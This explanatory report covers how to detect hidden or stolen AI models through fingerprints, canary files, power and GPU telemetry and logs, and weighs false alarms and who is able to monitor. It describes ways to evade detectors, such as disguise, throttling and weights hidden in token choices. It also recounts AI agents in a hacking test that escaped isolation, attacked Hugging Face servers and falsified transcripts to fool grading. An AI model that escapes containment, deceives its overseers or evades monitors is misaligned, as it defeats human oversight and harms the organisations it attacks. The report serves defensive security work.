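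The method requires knowing the model and its standing instructions, and having recordings from the candidate systems. The tests covered three data-centre GPUs and four server programs, but not llama.cpp or consumer graphics cards. An owner who can inspect the machine can find out which GPU it has without this method.

The method could be more useful to a developer whose closed model appears on someone else's service. The service might be reselling stolen access to the developer's own servers or running a stolen copy of the weights. Replies that didn't match those from the developer's own systems would suggest a copy. Nobody has tested the method for this purpose, and a service could also cause a mismatch by changing the prompts or the amount of randomness.

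### Decoy models that report when loaded

Hashes and fingerprints require somebody to find a suspicious model first. A canary model can instead alert its owner when someone else loads it. In computer security, a canary is a decoy that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, such as a fake password in a file. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* applies the idea to model weights.

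The method relies on a weakness in Pickle, an older Python file format that some AI software still uses. Loading a Pickle file can run code hidden inside it, which normally makes the format dangerous. NVIDIA's researchers added code that looks up a unique internet address when someone loads the model. The company that runs the address detects the lookup and alerts the model's owner. The model otherwise works as usual.

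A developer could put such a decoy file in private storage under a name likely to attract a thief. The alert would come when a thief loaded the file, possibly on a machine the developer did not know about. False alarms should be rare because authorised staff have no reason to open the decoy, but NVIDIA does not report a measured rate.

Canaries are suited to detecting theft by outsiders, who have to search for the weights and may not know which files are real. An employee who works with the model every day probably knows. A model trying to copy its own weights might or might not know, depending on how much it had learned about the developer's storage.

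The decoy can't send an alert from a machine without internet access, and it can't detect the theft of the real weights if the thief leaves the decoy alone. NVIDIA also recommends safer formats such as safetensors, which don't run code when loaded. A developer that follows this advice can still keep a Pickle decoy, but it may look out of place among the real models.

A canary helps the owner of a compromised host only if the intruder happens to load one there. Malware that downloads an ordinary open-weight model will not set off an alert.

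### Searching for secret weights

Other people could recognise an escaped closed model only if its developer had given them something to compare it with. In choosing what to share, the developer has to trade off how much it reveals against how many changes to the model the comparison can tolerate.

A hash is the safest fingerprint to share, since nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. Developers could give hashes of their secret models to security companies, which already use hashes to recognise malware. But this would find only exact copies of the files.

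AWM tolerates far more changes, but whoever runs the comparison needs some of the original weights. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the weights needed are the embeddings and the query and key matrices, which contain about 1.2 billion weights, or 18% of the model. Developers are unlikely to give that much of a secret model to every company that wants to scan its own computers.

A short fingerprint such as Zhang and colleagues' 224 numbers would be easier to share, but it reveals how many layers the model has. Zhang and colleagues also used such fingerprints to predict the benchmark scores of open models, with average errors of about two to three percentage points. Publishing the fingerprint of an unreleased model might therefore give competitors some idea of its ability, although the predictions may be less accurate for models much larger than those tested.

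The finder could instead calculate the suspicious file's fingerprint and send it to the developer, who would compare it with the original in private. This would keep the original fingerprint secret, but someone would first have to find the file and know which developers to ask. Calculating the fingerprint of a 7-billion-parameter model took under six minutes on one data-centre GPU. Because scores for related and unrelated models overlap, the developer should then confirm a match with a more precise method.

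Anyone who learns the secret prompt for a planted fingerprint can train the model not to respond to it or block the reply. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that developers should be able to plant many fingerprints, so that others remain if one leaks. A developer could also give a different set to each organisation that helps with the search, so that a leak from one would not expose the other sets.

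### Lawful copies of open models

This secrecy is unnecessary for open-weight models, because anyone can download the original, calculate its hash and compare its weights with those in a suspicious file. Open-weight models are also the easiest for intruders to get, and both Palisade's replication experiments and the Toronto worm used them.

Open models have many lawful copies, so an exact match for Qwen3.6-27B on an office computer doesn't show whether an intruder or an employee put it there. The same match on a payroll server would be much more suspicious.

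A confirmed match with a closed model would be stronger evidence than a match with an open one. Hardly anyone outside the developer and the cloud companies that host a closed model should have its weights, so a copy on an unrelated machine would be alarming no matter who owned it. However, closed models' fingerprints are also the hardest to obtain. To judge whether a copy of an open model is authorized, the owner has to rely on other records, such as which account created the file, when it arrived and whether any staff member had asked for it.

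## What quantization, throttling and disguise change

Most detection results so far come from models that ran unmodified, at full speed and without any attempt to hide them. An intruder might run a compressed copy (quantization), slow the model down (throttling) or make it resemble other work. Researchers have studied quantization and throttling mainly to save energy, and disguise mainly to learn whether somebody could hide training, so their results don't apply directly to detecting a hidden chatbot.

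### Smaller copies on more machines

Quantization probably affects detection most by increasing the number of machines that can run a model, and so the number an owner has to check. Guan and colleagues built a worm that used an open-weight model quantized to fit on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the worm set up a working copy of that model in 22 of 32 attempts. Quantization also shrinks a model's files and memory use, which makes the model harder to find by searching for very large files or unusually full GPU memory.

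Quantization can shrink a model only so far before the model stops being useful. In *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026), Vallecillos-Ruiz, d'Aloisio and colleagues tested 13 forms of quantization, from five methods, on six models with 6.7 to 70 billion parameters. The models had ten tries to fix each bug in a set of Java programs. Quantization cut memory use by up to 85%, and the quantized models fixed about as many bugs as the originals. But with two of the methods, the most extreme compression made every model's output unusable.

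The quantized models also tended to fix different bugs from the originals. A quantized copy therefore behaves somewhat differently from its original, which may partly explain why fingerprints based on a model's replies work so poorly on quantized copies.

Findings differ on how quantization affects speed and energy use. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found that it made the models slower and raised their energy use. In *Towards Green AI*, Basta (2026) tested ten forms of quantization on five models and four types of GPU, and found that the best used up to four times less energy on short answers, with almost no loss of accuracy. That comparison was with 32-bit weights, so the saving on a typical 16-bit release would be smaller.

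Much of the disagreement probably comes from the software. A quantized model has fewer bytes to fetch from memory, which saves time, but many programs convert the weights back to a longer format before multiplying them. If the conversion is slow, it can take more time than the smaller weights save. The hardware matters too. Phillips Ortega and Leon-Vega (2026) found in *Characterizing Energy Consumption in Large Language Models through Design Space Exploration* that lower precision sped up text generation more on some GPU generations than on others.

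Basta found that energy use closely followed running time, so average power (energy divided by time) can't have changed much. A power meter would show roughly the same wattage for a shorter or longer period. On a small device, quantization can make a model more conspicuous. In *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025), an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 kept about 60% of the GPU busy, while a 4-bit version kept all of it busy and used more energy.

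The contrast between prefill and decode should also survive. For a single user, decode performs one multiplication and one addition per weight, so:

operations per byte fetched = 16 ÷ bits per weight

A language model generating text for a single request performs 1 arithmetic operation per byte read from memory with 16-bit weights, and 4 with 4-bit weights. Both are far below 206, the ratio above which arithmetic limits an H200's speed. However, Rahman and Tajdari found that many quantized versions of an image classifier and GPT-2 fell in the range typical of training, so a rule based on this ratio alone could mistake a quantized model for a training run.

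None of the power and telemetry studies cited here reports how well a detector finds the same model before and after quantization.

### Running a model slowly

Limiting a GPU's power often does nothing to make a model less visible. Ma and colleagues tried a wide range of limits on an H200 during decode. The chip usually drew less than half its rated power, so the limits didn't restrict it, and speed changed by less than 3%. The limits mattered only when the model generated long answers to a large batch of requests, and the lowest limit then cut speed by up to 44%.

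Lowering the chip's clock speed had more effect. It saved up to 32% of the energy used in decode while slowing decode by less than 1%, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. Average power must therefore have fallen by nearly a third as well. A detector with a fixed power threshold would lose some of its margin.

Throttling doesn't remove the power signal, because much of a GPU's power doesn't depend on its clock speed. Ma and colleagues found that even a fivefold reduction in clock speed lowered power by a factor of only about 1.5. At normal speed, NVML showed the GPU busy less than half the time, because it kept waiting for the CPU to send the next piece of work. At lower clock speeds each piece took longer, so the GPU was busy for a larger share of the time. NVML also reports clock speed, so an owner who records power, utilization and clock speed would see all three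 change, unless someone has forged the readings.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, found that throttling slows inference sharply once the power limit is low enough. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on a server with two GPUs. It generated about 48 tokens per second under moderate power limits, but 3.1 times fewer under the lowest limit they tried. Each GPU drew about 420 W when unrestricted, which was much closer to the limits than the power draw of Ma and colleagues' chip. This probably explains why the two results differ.

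At the lowest limit, each token also took 2.5 times as much energy, counting the whole server. Power is energy per token multiplied by tokens per second:

power compared with the moderate limit = 2.5 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 0.81

With its GPUs limited, the server produced about a third of the text but drew about four-fifths of the power. The processors, fans and other components accounted for 41 to 45% of the server's energy across the tests, and limiting the GPUs had little effect on them. A meter at the wall measures this energy, which GPU telemetry doesn't include.

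On the small device, a mode with a slower GPU cut power by about 28% and made the model take about 26% longer. Slowing the memory cut power by 52% but made the model take 370% longer, as expected for a task that depends so heavily on memory speed.

### What slower output costs an agent

Someone chatting with a model would immediately notice a threefold slowdown, but it would delay an agent proportionally less because an agent spends part of its time waiting for other programs. Luo and colleagues' coding agent used 2,989 kJ per task at an average of 1,406 W, so each task took about 35 minutes. Their energy figures imply that the agent generated about 51,000 tokens per task, which would take 18 minutes at 48 tokens per second. If only generation became 3.1 times slower, a task would take about 73 minutes, roughly twice as long.

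The delay adds up in an attack that needs many model calls. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of its test network because it made hundreds of calls for each target. If every step took 3.1 times as long, the worm would need more than 15 days. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for detecting an intrusion.

This estimate is rough. Not every step depends on the model, and Guan and colleagues say their times may be optimistic because a shared pool of GPUs ran the inference in their main experiments. An attacker starting with one GPU could be slower even without throttling.

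An agent's pauses are also a possible clue. In eight hours of recordings by Luo and colleagues, the two GPUs together drew about 800 W while the model was working and about 150 W while it waited for tools. The CPU often stayed busy during those waits, running commands and tests. But many ordinary jobs also alternate between a CPU and a GPU, and Luo and colleagues didn't test whether a detector could recognise the pattern.

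### Five rounds of disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari ran the most extensive test of disguise. In each of five rounds, they designed new ways to make training look like something else and retrained their classifier on the results, ending up with 20 families of disguise. To see how well the classifier handled unfamiliar disguises, they trained it without each family in turn and tested it on the one left out.

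| Round | Kind of disguise | Detected by a classifier trained on no disguises | Detected after training on other disguises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other programs | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods, on one or several GPUs | 19–100% | 98–100% |
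| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the detector | Not tested | 43–87% |

In the table, a classifier trained without any disguised examples missed some disguises completely, while one trained on other disguises usually detected a new one. For new kinds of disguise, the second classifier detected an average of 95.2% of disguised training across the first four rounds, or 92.2% with the fifth round included. It detected 100% when its training data included the same kind of disguise.

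The average is a generous measure because it gives all 20 families equal weight. Five of them had detection rates below 90%, and somebody trying to hide training would likely choose a disguise that is hard to detect.

The fifth round's detection rate of 43 to 87% is also generous, because the classifier had already been retrained on a related attack. Before that retraining, its detection rate for these attacks was as low as 6%. Rahman and Tajdari call this round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. But they have released their classifier publicly, so anyone who uses it unchanged should assume that an opponent can study it.

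Some disguises created new evidence outside the GPU. During ordinary work, the rest of Rahman and Tajdari's desktop computer drew 68 to 80 W. Several kinds of disguise raised this to between 180 and 230 W by making the CPU work much harder. The GPU's own readings did not include the increase, but the researchers' smart plug recorded it.

### Disguise measured from outside the machine

Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 new recordings with their current probe to test four disguises on the same 17 models as before. They trained their classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the other, which mixed a small amount of training into a lot of inference, 48 to 88% of the time. This interval is wide because the result varied between models.

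They then added a test for the brief drop in power when a model's weights are updated. This raised detection of the difficult disguise to at least 98%. They had set the test's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on their own recordings, but the test did cause extra false alarms when they set the threshold on some recordings and checked it on others.

Disguise cut training speed by between 28 and 69% in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures. A run that would normally take 30 days would take between 42 and 98. For a company racing to train a large model, that is a serious delay, even if the disguise works.

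The signature check did at least as well without using examples of any disguise. Kimpson tested it on five kinds of disguise, including training under a power limit, and it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. But none of these disguises was designed to defeat the check, and Kimpson didn't test the mixture that Gargiulo and Kulp had found hardest to detect.

Kimpson also found a possible drawback of training a classifier on disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two versions of their classifier, one trained with examples of disguised training and one without. On Kimpson's recordings, the first version labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training. The second rarely made that mistake, but it completely missed one kind of hidden training. Including disguised examples may therefore make a classifier too likely to label normal inference as training,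 at least on a model and set-up that weren't in its training data.

### Hidden inference is a different problem

These results are fairly reassuring about hidden training, but not about hidden inference. Many of the tests involved training disguised as inference, whereas a stolen chatbot looks like inference without any disguise.

The detectors also relied on traces that are specific to training. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs, partly because the chips exchange data in distinctive ways, and Gargiulo and Kulp's added test depends on a weight update, which doesn't happen during inference. Disguising training reduced its speed by 28 to 69%, but this doesn't show how much disguising inference would slow it.

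An intruder can't entirely remove the demands that inference places on memory, so a detector might be able to rely on them. But they are less distinctive than a weight update, because games and simulations place similar demands on memory.

None of the studies cited here tests whether a detector can find deliberately hidden inference. The closest evidence on evasive software running on stolen computers comes from throttled cryptocurrency miners.

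Guan and colleagues did not build their worm to hide, and the compromised machines it ran on had no detection software. The worm left plenty of evidence, such as connections to unusual network ports, new login keys and stolen passwords reused across machines. They warn that it left these signs because their prototype was simple, and that another AI-driven worm might not leave them.

The worm also sometimes rewrote its own code to get around local security controls, although nobody had told it to modify itself. The researchers therefore checked each machine independently instead of relying on the worm's logs. A test of hidden inference would need the same independent checks. It would also need a detector trained to tell language models from other demanding programs, and a count of its false alarms on machines running no model.

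Publishing such a test in full could help attackers, because it would detail what the detector missed. Guan and colleagues have not published the worm's code, but they are arranging for vetted researchers to request access to it. A study of hidden inference might need a similar arrangement, in which researchers publish the detection rates but withhold the methods of hiding.

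## False alarms, and who is in a position to look

A test of a method for detecting hidden inference has to count false alarms because hidden models are presumably rare. If almost no machines run one, even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose a company owns 10,000 GPUs and one of them is running a hidden workload. Its detector catches 98.9% of hidden workloads and wrongly flags 3.06% of legitimate ones. Rahman and Tajdari measured these rates for training, not inference, so they are only illustrative here.

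false alarms = 9,999 × 0.0306 ≈ 306

chance that an alarm is real = 0.989 ÷ (0.989 + 306) ≈ 0.3%

The detector is still useful because it narrows the search from 10,000 machines to about 307. Its usefulness depends on how long each alarm takes to check. Elastic, which sells security software, advertises that AI has cut this time for its own analysts from 30 minutes to under three. Checking 307 alarms would take about 154 hours at 30 minutes each, or about 15 hours at three minutes each. The detector could produce hundreds more alarms the next time it runs.

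The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, some 300 times lower, for an alarm to have an even chance of being real. Prior suspicion also helps a great deal. If the company knew the intruder was on one of 100 particular machines, an alarm from the same detector would have a 25% chance of being real.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, and its user sets the threshold for raising an alarm. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms to miss less of it, and a cloud company to prefer a higher threshold that spares legitimate customers. The owner of a few idle machines can set the threshold as low as the regulator would.

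*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also a study of hidden training, reports one false alarm in 8.8 hours of monitoring a single GPU. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's 306 false alarms come from a single check, and their classifier can check every 15 seconds, so the higher number here doesn't mean this monitor is worse. The hourly figure is also very rough, because one alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible with anything from about 30 to 6,300 an hour across the fleet.

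### Repeated checks and independent signals

One remedy is to require several checks to agree. If their errors were independent, the example would change as follows.

| Flags required | Chance of catching the hidden workload | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.9% | 306 | 0.3% |
| 2 out of 2 | 97.8% | 9.4 | 9% |
| 3 out of 3 | 96.7% | 0.3 | 77% |

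Three independent checks would make a nearly useless alarm a good one, though they would lower detection by about two percentage points. But checks on the same machine are rarely independent. A server that processes long prompts all day may still resemble training a minute after the first check, so checking again with the same detector mostly repeats the mistake. Overlapping measurements are even less independent. Rahman and Tajdari's 30-second windows start every 15 seconds, so each shares half its readings with the next.

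Repeated observations catch most hidden training, but not all of it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power meter for a whole building and found that the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, yet they still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. If a day's 288 observations were independent, the meter would flag about 78 of them on a day of hidden training and about three on a day without it, so almost no run could escape. Up to 13% did escape, presumably because some runs stay hard to detect all day.

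Combining different kinds of evidence works better, provided they don't share a cause of error. Power, temperature and GPU utilization do share one, because demanding work of any kind raises all three. Gargiulo and Kulp's objection to on-chip readings also applies, since an intruder who can forge one of them can forge them all. A power meter at the wall, a network log kept on another machine and a search of the disk share far fewer causes of error.

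### The same load can be lawful

Better measurements can't remove every false alarm, because they can't establish whether a model is authorized. Suppose a detector recognised language models perfectly, and 100 of the company's 10,000 machines were running one that staff had installed for work. If an intruder ran a model on another machine, the detector would correctly report 101 models, but only one of those alarms, about 1%, would lead to the intruder.

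Comparing a machine's activity with a reference recording of permitted work tests whether the activity was declared, rather than whether it is a language model. Kimpson compares an alarm from such a check to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration. In one of Kimpson's tests, the GPU did all the computing for training but discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. The check flagged this run just as it flagged real training.

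Lawful local models are common, but their number is hard to estimate. Google's Chrome browser can download a small language model and run it on the user's computer, and Microsoft and Apple build small models into their operating systems. Researchers counted roughly 175,000 Ollama servers, but included only those that anyone on the internet can reach, so the number of people running models privately is presumably much higher.

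Companies often don't know about their own models. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* (2025) points out that any developer can install a model on a virtual machine, where the company's usual tools for managing access to AI services won't show it. Palo Alto Networks sells a product that searches for such models, so it benefits if the problem seems large, but the description is plausible. A company that doesn't know which models it runs would have to list its lawful ones before it could recognise an unlawful one.

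Models built into browsers and operating systems make even a strict policy harder to enforce. An owner who bans language models from office computers may still get alarms from a browser feature that nobody deliberately turned on. Built-in models are small, so a detector that looked only for large models would avoid many of these alarms, but it would also miss an intruder's small model.

A lawful model can also start up just after a break-in, when it looks most suspicious. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff first tried to analyse the July 2026 intrusion with commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, on their own machines. Someone watching a power meter would have seen what looked like a large, undeclared language model starting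 up on the company's network.

### What exposed the Hugging Face intrusion

According to OpenAI, the agents behind the attack ran on its own models and were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in environments that were meant to be isolated. They used an internal software store, Artifactory, to exchange messages, then exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator access to one of its clusters.

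METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. METR evaluates AI systems, and it carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Several signals pointed to the agents' activity, some of them well before the break-in.

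| Date in 2026 | Signal | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | A scan of network ports inside OpenAI's research environment | Traced it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory stopped working | Found that agents had taken control of it, and repaired it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | A combination of security alerts at Hugging Face | Identified the intrusion and removed the attacker |
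| 19 July | Unusual requests to OpenAI's identity services | Investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Stolen passwords and keys that both companies recognised | Connected the two investigations |

None of these signals came from readings of power or GPU memory, which would have helped little because the models never left OpenAI's hardware. Logs and credentials were more useful because they can show whether someone had permission to use the models. Using a stolen key is evidence of wrongdoing on any machine, whereas a language model drawing 300 W may be legitimate.

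A correct alarm is not enough, as the port scan shows. Two weeks before the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, staff had investigated the scan and knew that the agents were using Artifactory to communicate. They decided the test could continue. The alert presumably looked less serious than it was because hacking is expected in a hacking test. This is the permission problem again, since what mattered was whether the agents were attacking their assigned target.

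Neither company could easily have understood the incident alone. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it didn't know which model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. It emerged only then that Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in.

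### Logs and AI analysts have errors too

The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions because they wrongly believed that the test's scoring system would check how they had found their answers. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. A log that the suspect can alter is unreliable, like telemetry from a compromised machine, so an owner should keep at least some logs elsewhere.

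Hugging Face found the intrusion using a language model that sorted security alerts and looked for connections between them. Its staff then used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimate that this took hours instead of days. Such tools could make it practical to check hundreds of false alarms. But METR, which also had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, says they are often unreliable. A model also adds independent evidence only if it checks something besides the alerts the detector already reads, such as the disk or the login records.

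Elastic matched the stages of the attack to its existing detection rules. It recommends concentrating on outcomes, such as a program collecting passwords or a data-processing server suddenly opening a command line, instead of trusting everything an approved AI tool does. Elastic also lists habits that can distinguish an AI agent from a human attacker, such as repeating actions that have already succeeded or following a skilful exploit with a malformed command. It advises using them only as supporting evidence.

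This is sensible advice, but Elastic gives no false-positive rates, and it replayed the attack with invented data based on public accounts. Its rule for connections to language model services illustrates the base-rate problem. So much of this traffic is legitimate that Elastic suggests using the rule to learn what normal AI traffic looks like rather than as an alarm.

Decoys are less prone to false alarms, and OpenAI is adding decoy-based tripwires to its research systems. Decoys should work best inside a private network, away from the automated scans that made up much of the traffic to Symantec's decoy.

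### Detecting weights as they leave the developer

For a closed model, the developer's own network may be the best place to look. The developer knows which servers hold the weights, and any copy that leaves the network without permission is suspicious. OpenAI plans to monitor its approved network connections for stolen data and unusually large transfers. Checking transfer sizes should reveal a file of hundreds of gigabytes going to an unfamiliar address.

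It would miss weights hidden in ordinary traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls an inference server and encodes the weights in the model's choice of words, while each reply to a user still reads normally. The defence is to have a separate, trusted server check whether the model would have chosen those words.

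This is possible because the randomness in a chatbot's replies usually comes from a formula with a known starting number, called a seed. In one common method, the software adds a random number to each possible token's score and picks the highest total:

chosen token = the token with the largest (log of its probability + random number from the seed)

A trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation. Small rounding differences between machines sometimes change which token is chosen when two are almost tied, so the check has to accept a token that nearly won. A token that should have lost by a wide margin is evidence of tampering or a bug. The attacker can then hide information only in the few choices that were almost tied.

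Checking a reply also takes less computing time than writing it, because the text already exists and the trusted server can process all the tokens in parallel, as in prefill. Rinberg and colleagues put prefill at 3 to 10 times the speed of decode.

They tested the method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% and slowed the theft at least 200-fold. For a 1 TB model, they estimate that stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then the developer may have found the intruder, or the model may be out of date.

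The paper gives two different false-positive rates, under 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the main text. In a million checks, the first would mean fewer than 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100. Some of these alarms would still be useful, because the same check can reveal faults in the inference software.

The method covers only one route, so it doesn't apply to someone who steals a backup. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude cases where the model is intended to reveal the weights. The method doesn't help with open-weight models either, because an intruder can download them.

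### Who can look

The people best placed to recognise unauthorized inference are often not the ones who can measure it.

| Observer | What they can examine | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of the machine | Files, programs, memory, power and network traffic | Time and skill; an intruder may control the machine |
| Cloud company | Power, GPU readings, network traffic and sometimes memory | Customers' privacy; encrypted memory |
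| Security company | Alerts from many customers | Only machines that run its software |
| AI developer | Requests to its own service and data leaving its servers | Cannot see a copy running elsewhere |
| Government | Reports from others, and what the law lets it inspect | Legal limits on searches; little direct access |

Owners can observe the most, and they also decide what is allowed on their machines. But copying a computer's memory can expose employees' private messages, and in the European Union data protection law restricts how employers monitor staff. Reading power use is less intrusive than copying memory. Rahman and Tajdari call their telemetry privacy-preserving because it doesn't reveal code, weights or training data. However, Fu and colleagues inferred a writer's age from a GPU's power use, so power readings can still reveal personal information.

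A cloud company doesn't know what each customer has permitted, so an automatic shutdown after every alarm would mostly disrupt innocent customers. Asking the customer whether a workload is theirs is less disruptive. The customer can confirm that an intruder's workload is unauthorized, but asking doesn't help if the customer is the one running a stolen model.

AI developers can detect misuse of models that they host. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic detected a group using the company's coding agent in a campaign against about 30 organisations (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state, and the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own hardware or on stolen hardware, no developer would have seen the requests.

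Governments have the least direct access to private machines. In the United States, for example, investigators generally need a warrant to search one without the owner's consent, and a statistical alarm with a 0.3% chance of being right would be very weak grounds for a warrant. Governments are better placed to collect reports and warn others. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources. Tracking large data centres is feasible, but it would miss a capable model running on a gaming PC.

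### Layered detection and the decision to act

Mittelsteadt and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that no single mechanism or organisation can reliably detect AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. An attack may use several models and services from several companies, so each observer sees only part of it. They propose combining five measures, an approach they call detection-in-depth.

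Agents would carry verifiable identifiers when dealing with critical infrastructure, such as power or water companies. Decoy systems would attract hostile agents and show how they behave, and AI tools would sort the resulting alerts. Agent providers would report threats in a standard format, and an international exchange would combine reports from different organisations.

An intruder has no reason to give a model an honest identifier. But if legitimate agents normally had one, an agent without one would stand out, much as an undeclared workload does. The proposed exchange addresses a problem that was obvious in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence and took days to combine it.

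The proposal is about agents' behaviour on networks and doesn't cover finding the hardware they run on. Mittelsteadt and colleagues do mention malware that could work inside a victim's network with little or no contact with its operators. Such malware would need a model nearby and would produce less of the outside traffic that has exposed past attacks, so memory use, power draw and weight files on the victim's machines would become more valuable evidence.

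Detection helps only if somebody acts on the warning. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold in developers' safety frameworks for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They call ordinary security tools essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend agreed escalation procedures with regular exercises, and ask governments to consider mandatory reporting.

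*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a warning system used by intelligence agencies. Its seven indicators include unauthorized acquisition of resources, deception and self-preservation. Its scale runs from level 0, with no sign of trouble, to level 5, at which controls have failed and harm is widespread. Evidence found only in research is level 1, and isolated incidents in real use can raise the level to 2. The scale may help policymakers follow a trend, but it doesn't help someone who notices suspicious activity on their GPU decide whether to disconnect it.

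OpenAI has since adopted a more concrete rule. It now uses AI to monitor its models' written reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The rule is reasonable for rare and specific alerts. With the detector in the example of 10,000 GPUs, staff would have half an hour to identify about 306 false alarms before they had to start pausing legitimate work.
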